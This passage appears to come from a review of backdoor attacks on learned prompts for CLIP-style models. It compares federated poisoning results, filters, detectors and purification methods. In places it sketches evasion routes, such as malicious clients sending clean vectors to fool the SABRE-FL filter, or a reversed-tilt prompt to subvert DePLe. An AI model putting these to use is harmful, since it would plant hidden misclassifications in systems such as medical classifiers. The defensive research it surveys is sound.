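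In the same year, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) studied the same threat in *SABRE-FL*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They are not the group behind BAPLe++. They adapted the attack of Bai and colleagues and made 25% of the clients malicious. The table shows both teams' results, in per cent, for the four datasets they share. The BadPromptFL figures are for CLIP's vision transformer with data spread evenly over the clients.

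| Dataset | BadPromptFL: accuracy without attack | BadPromptFL: accuracy under attack | BadPromptFL: attack success | SABRE-FL: accuracy without attack | SABRE-FL: accuracy under attack | SABRE-FL: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 97.85 | 97.12 | 83.48 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 41.7 |
| Pets | 93.68 | 92.97 | 63.26 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 16.3 |
| Textures (DTD) | 74.17 | 73.05 | 67.38 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 34.8 |
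| Aircraft | 42.78 | 43.29 | 85.54 | 32.3 | 32.8 | 93.9 |

Zhang and colleagues tested four more datasets, on which the attack succeeded between 83% and 97% of the time. Across all eight datasets in this setting, the success rate averaged 83% and exceeded 90% on only three, although their abstract mentions rates above 90%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than about one point, so a participant who measured it would notice nothing.

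The attack in SABRE-FL was much weaker, except on aircraft. Its noise limit was 4 colour steps, half that of BadPromptFL. Each malicious client also had its own trigger, so the attackers may have pulled the shared prompt in different directions. A single attacker who trains the whole prompt does far better than either group of malicious clients, as BadCLIP's 99% showed, so averaging gives the participants some protection.

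The attack's success depends heavily on the share of malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 40% on four datasets and found that success approached 100% in most cases once the share passed 20%. In the tests by Khan, Chandio and Anwar, success exceeded 80% on most datasets only when at least half the clients were malicious. Controlling a fifth of the participants might be easy in an open project that anybody can join, but it would be very hard in a group of ten hospitals that know each other.

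When Zhang and colleagues distributed the data unevenly, giving each client images from different classes, the attack's average success rate with the vision transformer was 88%, slightly higher than with evenly spread data.

### Filtering out malicious participants

The server can try to leave suspicious contributions out of the average. Zhang and colleagues tested four rules for doing this, all older than this way of training prompts, on five datasets and two versions of CLIP. The results varied too much for any of the rules to be dependable. One rule, Multi-Metric, combines several measures of how unusual a contribution is. With the vision transformer, it cut the attack's success rate from 71% to 2% on textures but left it at 88% on flowers. With the ResNet-50 version, it left the rate above 95% on four of the five datasets.

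A defense that lowers the attack's success rate can also make the prompt less useful. FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose contributions look alike, reduced the attack's success rate on satellite images to 0.4% with ResNet-50. But clean accuracy fell from 76% to 32%, below the 37.5% that the model reaches with a written prompt and no training.

Khan, Chandio and Anwar designed a filter called SABRE-FL specifically for prompts. A trigger has to shift an image's vector to have any effect, so a program might learn to recognise the shift. The server adds triggers to images from Caltech101, a public dataset, and trains a small neural network to tell their vectors from those of clean images. During federated training, each client sends the server the vectors of its training images along with its prompt. The server runs the network on the vectors, averages each client's scores,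 and excludes the m clients with the highest averages, where m is the number it assumes to be malicious.

The table shows the attack success rate (%) with this filter and with two older rules. The median rule takes the middle value of all clients' contributions for each number in the prompt. FLAME groups similar contributions, limits their size and adds noise.

| Dataset | No defence | Median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
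|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Pets | 16.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 34.8 | 28.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 79.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food101 | 20.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The filter gave the lowest attack success rate on every dataset and hardly changed clean accuracy. The detector had not been trained on any of these datasets, and it worked about as well when trained on flowers as when trained on Caltech101, so the shift seems similar across subjects. The filter was less effective with 32 clients, where the attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time on aircraft and 14.1% on textures.

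The filter also failed on some datasets when the clients' data differed a lot. Khan, Chandio and Anwar divided the classes among clients at five levels of unevenness. On the aircraft dataset, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 0.1% at the most even level. At the second most uneven level, it cut the rate only from 86.7% to 83.9%, and at the most uneven level, the rate was higher with the filter (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). The filter may have removed honest clients by mistake, which would explain the increase. If a quarter of the clients are malicious and the server excludes the same number of honest ones, the malicious share of the rest rises to a third. A detector could easily make this mistake if an honest client had only a few classes and their vectors were unusual.

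The server also has to choose m without knowing how many attackers there are. In a test on textures, the attack succeeded 11.3% of the time when one malicious client escaped the filter and 25.5% when four did. Excluding one or two honest clients as well usually did little harm.

The most serious weakness is probably that the filter screens clients by the image vectors they send and does not examine their prompts. Nothing ensures that the vectors come from the images used to train the prompt, so a malicious client could train on triggered images and send the server the vectors of clean ones. Khan, Chandio and Anwar did not test this, and it is hard to see how the filter would detect it.

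The filter also reduces the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Khan, Chandio and Anwar argue that the vectors reveal little because the encoder is frozen and was never trained to preserve the details of individual pictures. This may make images hard to reconstruct, but the server also has the text encoder and can compare each vector with any description, which is how CLIP classifies images. A server that receives the vectors of a hospital's scans could try to sort them by diagnosis.

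### Is anybody exposed?

The first reason to doubt the risk is that it isn't obvious why users would pay a stranger for a prompt they could train themselves. Training a prompt takes so few resources that almost anyone can do it, which is also why almost anyone can attack one. Khan, Chandio and Anwar ran most of their experiments on graphics cards with 12 GB of memory. A user who wants to run a frozen model needs suitable hardware anyway, and the training software is free. A user who can send a provider 16 labelled images per class already has all the data that the training requires.

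Some users have reason to get a prompt from a supplier because the supplier has data they lack. A small clinic may have no labelled scans of a rare disease, so a prompt from a large hospital could be very useful to it. But the clinic would also have few or no examples to test the prompt on, so if a market for learned prompts develops, the customers who most want prompts may be the least able to check them.

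A second objection is that a prompt backdoor takes more effort than adversarial noise, because the attacker needs access to both the prompt and the inputs, not just the inputs. The backdoor allows a fainter or simpler trigger, but the attacker has other options. People who download prompts from strangers probably also download whole models and code from them, and these give an attacker more power than a prompt does.

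The published evidence does little to show that backdoored prompts are a threat in practice. *PoisonPrompt*, *TrojanWave*, *BAPLe++*, *BadPromptFL* and *SABRE-FL* all describe the threat as realistic, but none of them gives figures for how many learned prompts people publish, download or buy, or reports a case outside a laboratory in which a backdoored prompt harmed anyone.

The closest existing practice to exchanging learned prompts is in image generation, where users of open models such as Stable Diffusion share textual inversion embeddings. These are small files of trained vectors that add a new subject or style to a frozen model. People are therefore willing to load a stranger's vectors into a model they trust. However, these files affect the images a model generates, so the attacks on classifiers don't carry over to them directly.

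Federated learning is in commercial use, but apparently not to learn prompts. Khan, Chandio and Anwar give Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk assessment at the Chinese bank WeBank as examples of federated learning in general.

It is also unclear whether the attacks would work on closed models, which customers can use only over the internet. All the attacks used models with public weights. A closed model normally accepts only text, images or sound, so a customer can't enter the vectors of a learned prompt. A frame of pixels is an exception because the customer can add it to a picture before sending it, but training the frame is much harder without a copy of the model. The model's owner could let customers upload their own learned prompts. It could also train prompts for them, but it already controls the weights and would not need a prompt to plant a backdoor.

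The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor causes no visible trouble until somebody triggers it, and even then a wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake. But without known incidents, the case for worrying about prompt backdoors rests on laboratory results and on guesses about how people will use prompts in future.

### The same mechanism as a watermark

An honest supplier can also use a backdoor as a watermark, to show that a competitor is using its prompt without permission. Learned prompts are easy to copy, so the supplier trains a secret rule into the prompt, such as "give class 3 whenever this pattern appears", and later sends images with the pattern to the competitor's system. If the answers follow the rule, the competitor is probably using the supplier's prompt. WVPrompt does this for visual prompts, and the *PromptCARE* paper that Yao and colleagues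 cite for prompt-as-a-service also concerns watermarks.

A watermark need not be nearly as reliable as an attack. Suppose the task has ten classes and the provider sends 20 images with the pattern, none of which belongs to the secret class. If an unrelated prompt has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving that class for each image, the probability of getting it for at least ten of the 20 is about seven in a million. A rule that works only half the time is therefore enough to identify a copy. This calculation fails if the pattern also misleads the model when it uses other people's prompts. A provider who used trained noise as the pattern without testing it on independent prompts could accuse an innocent competitor.

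Watermarks make it harder to identify malicious prompts. A hidden rule in a purchased prompt may be a watermark that protects the supplier's property, and a customer cannot tell it from an attack by examining the trained values. Prompt purification, which trains a replacement for a suspect prompt, could remove either a watermark or an attack. Customers have good reason to object to watermarks too, because anyone who learns a watermark's secret pattern can use it to produce wrong answers.

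## Detecting and repairing a backdoored prompt

A user's options for dealing with a suspect prompt depend on what they have. With the prompt and the frozen model, they can search for a pattern that activates a backdoor. If they also have clean labelled examples, they can train a replacement prompt. An operator who can change neither the prompt nor the model can still alter the inputs before classification. Many of the tools come from research on weight backdoors, and Bai and colleagues found that several of them fail against BadCLIP, their attack on input-conditioned prompts.

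### Why tools for weight backdoors fit badly

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, assumes that the trigger is a small patch. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The method measures this difference with an anomaly index, and a value above 2 normally counts as a warning. (Bai and colleagues state this rule backwards but interpret their results correctly.) On the Caltech101 photographs, BadCLIP's index was very low, like a clean model's.

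BadCLIP's trigger is faint noise over the whole image, so a search that favours changing few pixels is unlikely to find it. Jindal and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse and a similar method, Pixel Backdoor, to input-conditioned prompts. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than chance, and Pixel Backdoor scored 0.687.

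Bai and colleagues tested a pruning method called CLP, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in the input. When CLP removed enough neurons to disable the backdoor, clean accuracy fell sharply. A backdoor in a model's weights may depend on a few neurons that do little else, but a backdoored prompt leaves the encoders unchanged. The trigger passes through the same neurons as the rest of the image, so there may be none that a defender can remove without a large loss of clean accuracy.

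Further training on clean data did not help much either. On the classes seen in training, the attack's success rate was 99.7% without a defence, 98.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.1% after FT-SAM, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning. CleanCLIP, a method for repairing poisoned CLIP models, lowered the rate to 89.2%. Bai and colleagues do not say which parts of the model these methods updated. They also tried to detect triggered images with TeCo, which checks whether the model's answers stay consistent when an image is corrupted in various ways. Its AUROC was 0.55.

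Some other tools check whether triggered images form their own cluster in the image encoder's output. A prompt backdoor need not produce one, as the BAPLe plots showed, because the text vectors can move toward the triggered images. In Bai and colleagues' plots of BadCLIP, triggered images from ten ImageNet classes also stayed apart from one another. Khan and colleagues warn that clustering tools may therefore miss such attacks. An inspector could instead look for a cluster in the output of BadCLIP's prompt generator, but a fixed prompt has no generator to inspect.

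Triggered inputs can be recognisable even if they don't form a cluster. The SABRE-FL filter for federated training, for example, learned to distinguish their vectors from those of clean inputs. In the TrojanWave experiments on audio, the model was generally more confident about triggered recordings than clean ones. Hanif and colleagues suggest using this as a warning sign but did not test a detector based on it. Such a detector would have to avoid flagging clean recordings that are easy to classify.

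### Searching for a trigger without labelled data

Jindal and colleagues designed a detector, CLIP-Inspector, for prompts like BadCLIP's. It needs full access to the delivered model, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can show unrelated subjects. For each class c on the list, it searches for noise that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq c}s_j(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255$$

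D is the set of unlabelled images, and s_c is the cosine similarity between an image and class c. The bracketed expression is s_c minus the image's highest similarity to any other class. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this search can change every pixel, but only slightly. It takes only 32 steps per class.

CLIP-Inspector then tests each noise pattern on images it did not use in the search. For a backdoored class, the pattern should have a high success rate on these images, and the search should have achieved a large lead. The detector combines the two measures into one score per class and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average. Noise can also mislead a clean model, but comparing classes helps distinguish this from a backdoor, which should make one class stand out.

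Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. The detector classified 47 correctly. Flagging every model as backdoored would have been correct for 40, so the AUROC of 0.973 is better evidence that the method works. The default threshold may need adjusting. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed the threshold about two-thirds of the time. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored, if the auditor has some.

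The reconstructed noise can also help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled images and briefly trained the model on them. This reduced the success rate of the attacker's own trigger to below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than about one point. Unlike detection, the repair requires labelled images.

### Pushing a new prompt away from the infected one

Prompt purification doesn't require finding the trigger. Hanif et al. and Khan et al. each propose a version that leaves the model frozen and trains a new prompt on a small set of clean labelled examples. Both add a training term that rewards distance from the infected prompt.

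Write p′ for the infected prompt, p for the new one and L_clean for the average cross-entropy loss on clean examples. Hanif and colleagues' method, TrojanWave-Defense, solves

$$\min_{p}\ L_{\text{clean}}(p)-\lambda\,\lVert p-p'\rVert_2$$

where λ sets the strength of the push. Khan and colleagues' method, DePLe, solves

$$\min_{p}\ L_{\text{clean}}(p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert w_i(p)-w_i(p')\rVert_2^2$$

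where K is the number of classes and w_i(p) is the text vector of class i with prompt p, scaled to length 1.

The three-dimensional example from the discussion of fixed prompts shows why clean examples alone may not be enough to repair a prompt. In that example, the infected prompt tilts the text vector for "cat" towards the trigger's direction and the one for "dog" away from it. Clean images don't vary in that direction, and the model already classifies them with great confidence. The clean loss is therefore almost zero, so when training starts from the infected prompt, this loss provides almost no gradient to undo the tilt, but the distance term does.

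TrojanWave-Defense measures the distance between the trained values of the two prompts, while DePLe measures the distance between the class vectors they produce. With a CoOp-style prompt, the text encoder may turn two very different sets of values into nearly the same class vectors, so a prompt could change a lot by TrojanWave-Defense's measure and still keep its backdoor. DePLe avoids this problem by acting on the vectors the model uses to classify. It could still fail, because a similar shift in every class vector would leave the ranking of the classes almost unchanged.

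The distance term in DePLe also can't exceed 4, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. In TrojanWave-Defense the distance has no upper limit, so a large λ or very long training could push the prompt far away and reduce accuracy. Hanif and colleagues train for 50 passes through the data.

Finally, TrojanWave-Defense starts from the infected prompt, while DePLe starts from a new prompt and uses the infected one only as a reference. At TrojanWave-Defense's starting point, the distance from the infected prompt is zero, so the push has no direction yet. The clean loss has to determine the first step, and the push then continues in that direction.

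Either method could overcorrect. If the tilt in the example were reversed, the trigger would turn cats into dogs instead of dogs into cats. A triggered cat image would have a cosine of 0 with "cat" and 0.321 with "dog". The success rate for the attacker's target, "cat", would be zero, but the trigger would still cause errors. Both papers report how often triggered inputs receive the target class after purification, but not how often they receive the correct one.

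### Results for audio prompts

The table shows TrojanWave-Defense's results in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of a new prompt trained for 100 passes through clean data, the same number of passes as the infected prompt had during the attack and purification combined.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy of purified prompt | Accuracy of new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
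| Beijing-Opera | 100.00 | 0.00 | 93.75 | 97.92 |
| CREMA-D | 100.00 | 0.00 | 41.30 | 18.47 |
| ESC50-Actions | 83.33 | 8.33 | 95.00 | 97.50 |
| ESC50 | 88.78 | 0.00 | 98.00 | 96.00 |
| GT-Music-Genre | 92.18 | 5.03 | 75.00 | 80.50 |
| NS-Instruments | 99.29 | 28.80 | 65.16 | 63.65 |
| RAVDESS | 99.76 | 70.19 | 45.62 | 40.94 |
| SESA | 84.21 | 52.63 | 89.52 | 92.38 |
| TUT2017 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 81.52 | 83.76 |
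| UrbanSound8K | 80.35 | 2.07 | 84.72 | 82.55 |
| VocalSound | 97.19 | 6.68 | 80.90 | 79.38 |
| Average | 93.19 | 15.79 | 77.31 | 75.73 |

Purification removed nearly all of the attack on most datasets, and average clean accuracy rose from 73.42% with the infected prompts to 77.31%. It was much less effective on RAVDESS (emotional speech) and SESA (surveillance sounds). On RAVDESS, FlowMur, the older attack with trained noise, succeeded 83% of the time after purification, compared with 13% to 17% for attacks that used a whistle. The trained noise may mislead the model on RAVDESS with little contribution from the prompt.

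A user who doesn't know whether a prompt is infected can apply the method anyway. When Hanif and colleagues used it on clean prompts, average accuracy fell only from 76.20% to 76.14%.

### DePLe compared with altering the image

Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four training-free ways of altering an image before classification. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 30, discards fine detail. Their version of feature squeezing replaces each pixel with the median of a small area around it. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. The table shows BAPLe's success rate with each defence and, in the last row, average clean accuracy.

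| Model and dataset | No defence | Blur | JPEG | Feature squeezing | Pixel deflection | DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 0.996 | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.638 | 0.051 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.995 | 0.518 | 0.460 | 0.657 | 0.318 | 0.334 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.991 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.587 | 0.476 | 0.192 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.514 | 0.308 |
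| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.996 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 0.965 | 0.539 | 0.425 |
| PLIP, Kather | 0.982 | 0.662 | 0.555 | 0.819 | 0.426 | 0.212 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 0.964 | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.918 | 0.966 | 0.466 |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 0.968 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.369 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 0.955 | 0.543 | 0.453 | 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.666 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 0.905 | 0.833 | 0.687 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.516 |
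| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.736 | 0.991 | 0.664 |
| Average attack success | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Average clean accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

DePLe reduced the attack's success rate more than any other defence in nine of the twelve pairings, and it was the only defence that raised average clean accuracy. The size of the reduction varied a lot. The success rate fell from 0.996 to 0.051 for MedCLIP on COVID, but only from 0.955 to 0.666 for QuiltNet on Kather. Averaged over all pairings, the attack still worked on 40% of images, which is a serious threat.

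Blur and feature squeezing lowered clean accuracy by only about one point on average, but they left most attacks working. This may be because BAPLe's trigger includes a visible patch as well as faint noise. A filter that disturbs the noise leaves the patch, a 24-by-24-pixel logo, largely intact, and in one of the earlier experiments on Kather the patch alone succeeded 83% of the time.

JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by five points on average and by 15 for PLIP on DigestPath. Pixel deflection was the most damaging. It cut PLIP's clean accuracy on Kather from 0.878 to 0.259 and raised the attack's success rate for both models on DigestPath. JPEG compression beat DePLe on both measures for QuiltNet on DigestPath, but a user without access to the trigger cannot tell in advance which filter will work.

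### Would a new prompt do as well?

A user with enough clean examples to purify a prompt could instead train a new one that the attacker had no part in making. Training a prompt takes little data and modest hardware, so purification is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate or safer prompt than starting again.

Khan and colleagues argue that DePLe produces more accurate prompts than clean training does. On Kather, DePLe's prompts reached an accuracy of 0.943 with PLIP and 0.962 with QuiltNet, compared with 0.908 and 0.899 for the clean prompts in the original BAPLe paper. When they removed the infected prompt from the objective and trained on the clean loss alone, the gain disappeared. They suggest that pushing the class vectors away from the infected prompt's vectors also separates the classes better. Over all twelve pairings of model and dataset, however, DePLe was more accurate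 than the earlier clean prompts in seven and less accurate in five, with an average gain of about one point. Pushing away from an uninfected prompt might also work just as well, but Khan and colleagues did not test this.

The paper also does not report how often the attack succeeded against the prompts trained without the infected reference, which is the figure a user would need most. If the trigger succeeded on 5% of images with a new prompt, DePLe's average of 40% would be far worse than starting again. If it succeeded on 70%, because the noise alone misleads the model, DePLe would offer protection that ordinary training does not.

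Hanif and colleagues make a similar case for TrojanWave-Defense, and they also give no attack success rate for the new prompts trained on clean data. They report an average accuracy of 77.31% for the purified prompts and 75.73% for the new ones. But the difference comes from CREMA-D, where the new prompt did very badly. Without that dataset, the new prompts are slightly ahead, at 81.5% against 80.9%.

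Purification would make most sense for a user who has only a few labelled examples and bought the prompt because the supplier had many more. TrojanWave-Defense might keep some of what the supplier's prompt had learned, since it starts from that prompt. DePLe seems less suitable because it starts from scratch and moves away from the supplied prompt. Neither paper tests the case where the user has fewer examples than the attacker. Hanif and colleagues also warn that purification may strengthen the backdoor if the supposedly clean examples are poisoned. Training a new prompt on those examples would be risky too. Users without any labelled examples can use a written prompt instead, though it is usually less accurate.

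### Defences for an object detector

Raj and Arora did not test purification on TrAP, their attack on open-vocabulary object detectors, arguing that retraining is not an option for users who pay someone else to adapt the model. This dismisses retraining rather quickly, because the user in their scenario supplies the labelled data and could presumably train a prompt with the necessary hardware and skill. They tested only defences that leave the prompt and model unchanged, using the Vehicles dataset with "Bus" as the target class.

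PatchDrop divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and blacks out some of them at random. The other defence changes the name the user types for the target class. The table gives the attack's success rate and, as before, mean average precision (mAP).

| Defence | Attack success | mAP, clean images | mAP, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 64.9 | 15.1 |
| PatchDrop, 10% of squares | 0.79 | 61.9 | 14.4 |
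| PatchDrop, 20% of squares | 0.75 | 58.7 | 13.5 |
| PatchDrop, 50% of squares | 0.63 | 43.9 | 9.4 |
| "Bus" becomes "Buses" | 0.71 | 64.0 | 24.3 |
| "Bus" becomes "Omnibus" | 0.49 | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| "Bus" becomes "A Bus" | 0.04 | 62.9 | 29.4 |

Blacking out half the image harmed the detector more than the attack. But renaming "Bus" to "A Bus" lowered the attack's success rate from 0.79 to 0.04 and reduced mAP on clean images by only two points. Raj and Arora suggest that the prompt had overfit to the exact word "Bus".

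The last column shows that this defence, though simple, did not stop the patch from disrupting detection. With "A Bus", mAP on triggered images was less than half of what it was on clean ones. "Omnibus" gave nearly the same mAP on triggered images, but the attack succeeded twelve times as often. The success rate counts only detections with a confidence above 0.5, so "A Bus" may mainly have pushed the false detections below that threshold. A real user would also have to rename every class, because they would not know which one the attacker had chosen.

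Raj and Arora also tried PAD, a defence that looks for suspicious patches and covers them. They tested it on a version of the attack with a checkerboard trigger. The attack's success rate rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, because PAD often covered parts of the object instead of the trigger.

### Prompts that repair poisoned weights

A learnable prompt can also protect a user from a backdoor in the model itself. *Neural Antidote* (2025) describes a method for CLIP models with poisoned weights. The method reconstructs a likely trigger, then trains prompts that stop the model from assigning triggered images to the target class, without changing the weights. According to the paper, this made the models more resistant to several strong backdoor attacks.

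The method relies on triggered images having different vectors from real images of the target class, even though both lie close enough to the target's text vector to get the same answer. Moving the text vectors can therefore put a boundary between the two groups, the reverse of what BAPLe does. Each class has its own context vectors, so training can move one class's text vector with less effect on the others than if they shared one context. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) also repairs backdoored models with prompts, but on the image side.

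Starting again is much less attractive here, because training a new CLIP takes hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. However, we can learn little about backdoored prompts from these results. The BadCLIP attack that *Neural Antidote* covers is the weight backdoor by Liang and colleagues, not the prompt attack of the same name by Bai and colleagues.

### Attackers who expect the defence

The purification results come from attacks that were not designed to resist purification. Khan and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat DePLe to future work, and Hanif and colleagues report no such attacks against TrojanWave-Defense. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could overcome renaming by training with several versions of each class name, but they did not test this. Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on BadCLIP and three adapted older attacks, none of which was designed to evade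 this detector.

An attacker who expects TrojanWave-Defense could simulate the defense while training the prompt and look for a backdoor that survives it. BadBone already simulates the user's prompt training in a similar way.

DePLe may have a weakness, because it pushes the new prompt away from one that the attacker supplied. In the three-dimensional example, an attacker could deliver a prompt with the tilt reversed, so that "cat" leans away from the trigger's direction and "dog" leans towards it. The push would then favour a new prompt with the opposite tilt, which turns triggered dogs into cats. Nobody has tested whether a real text encoder would allow this. The attacker would not have this influence over a new prompt trained without reference to the old one.
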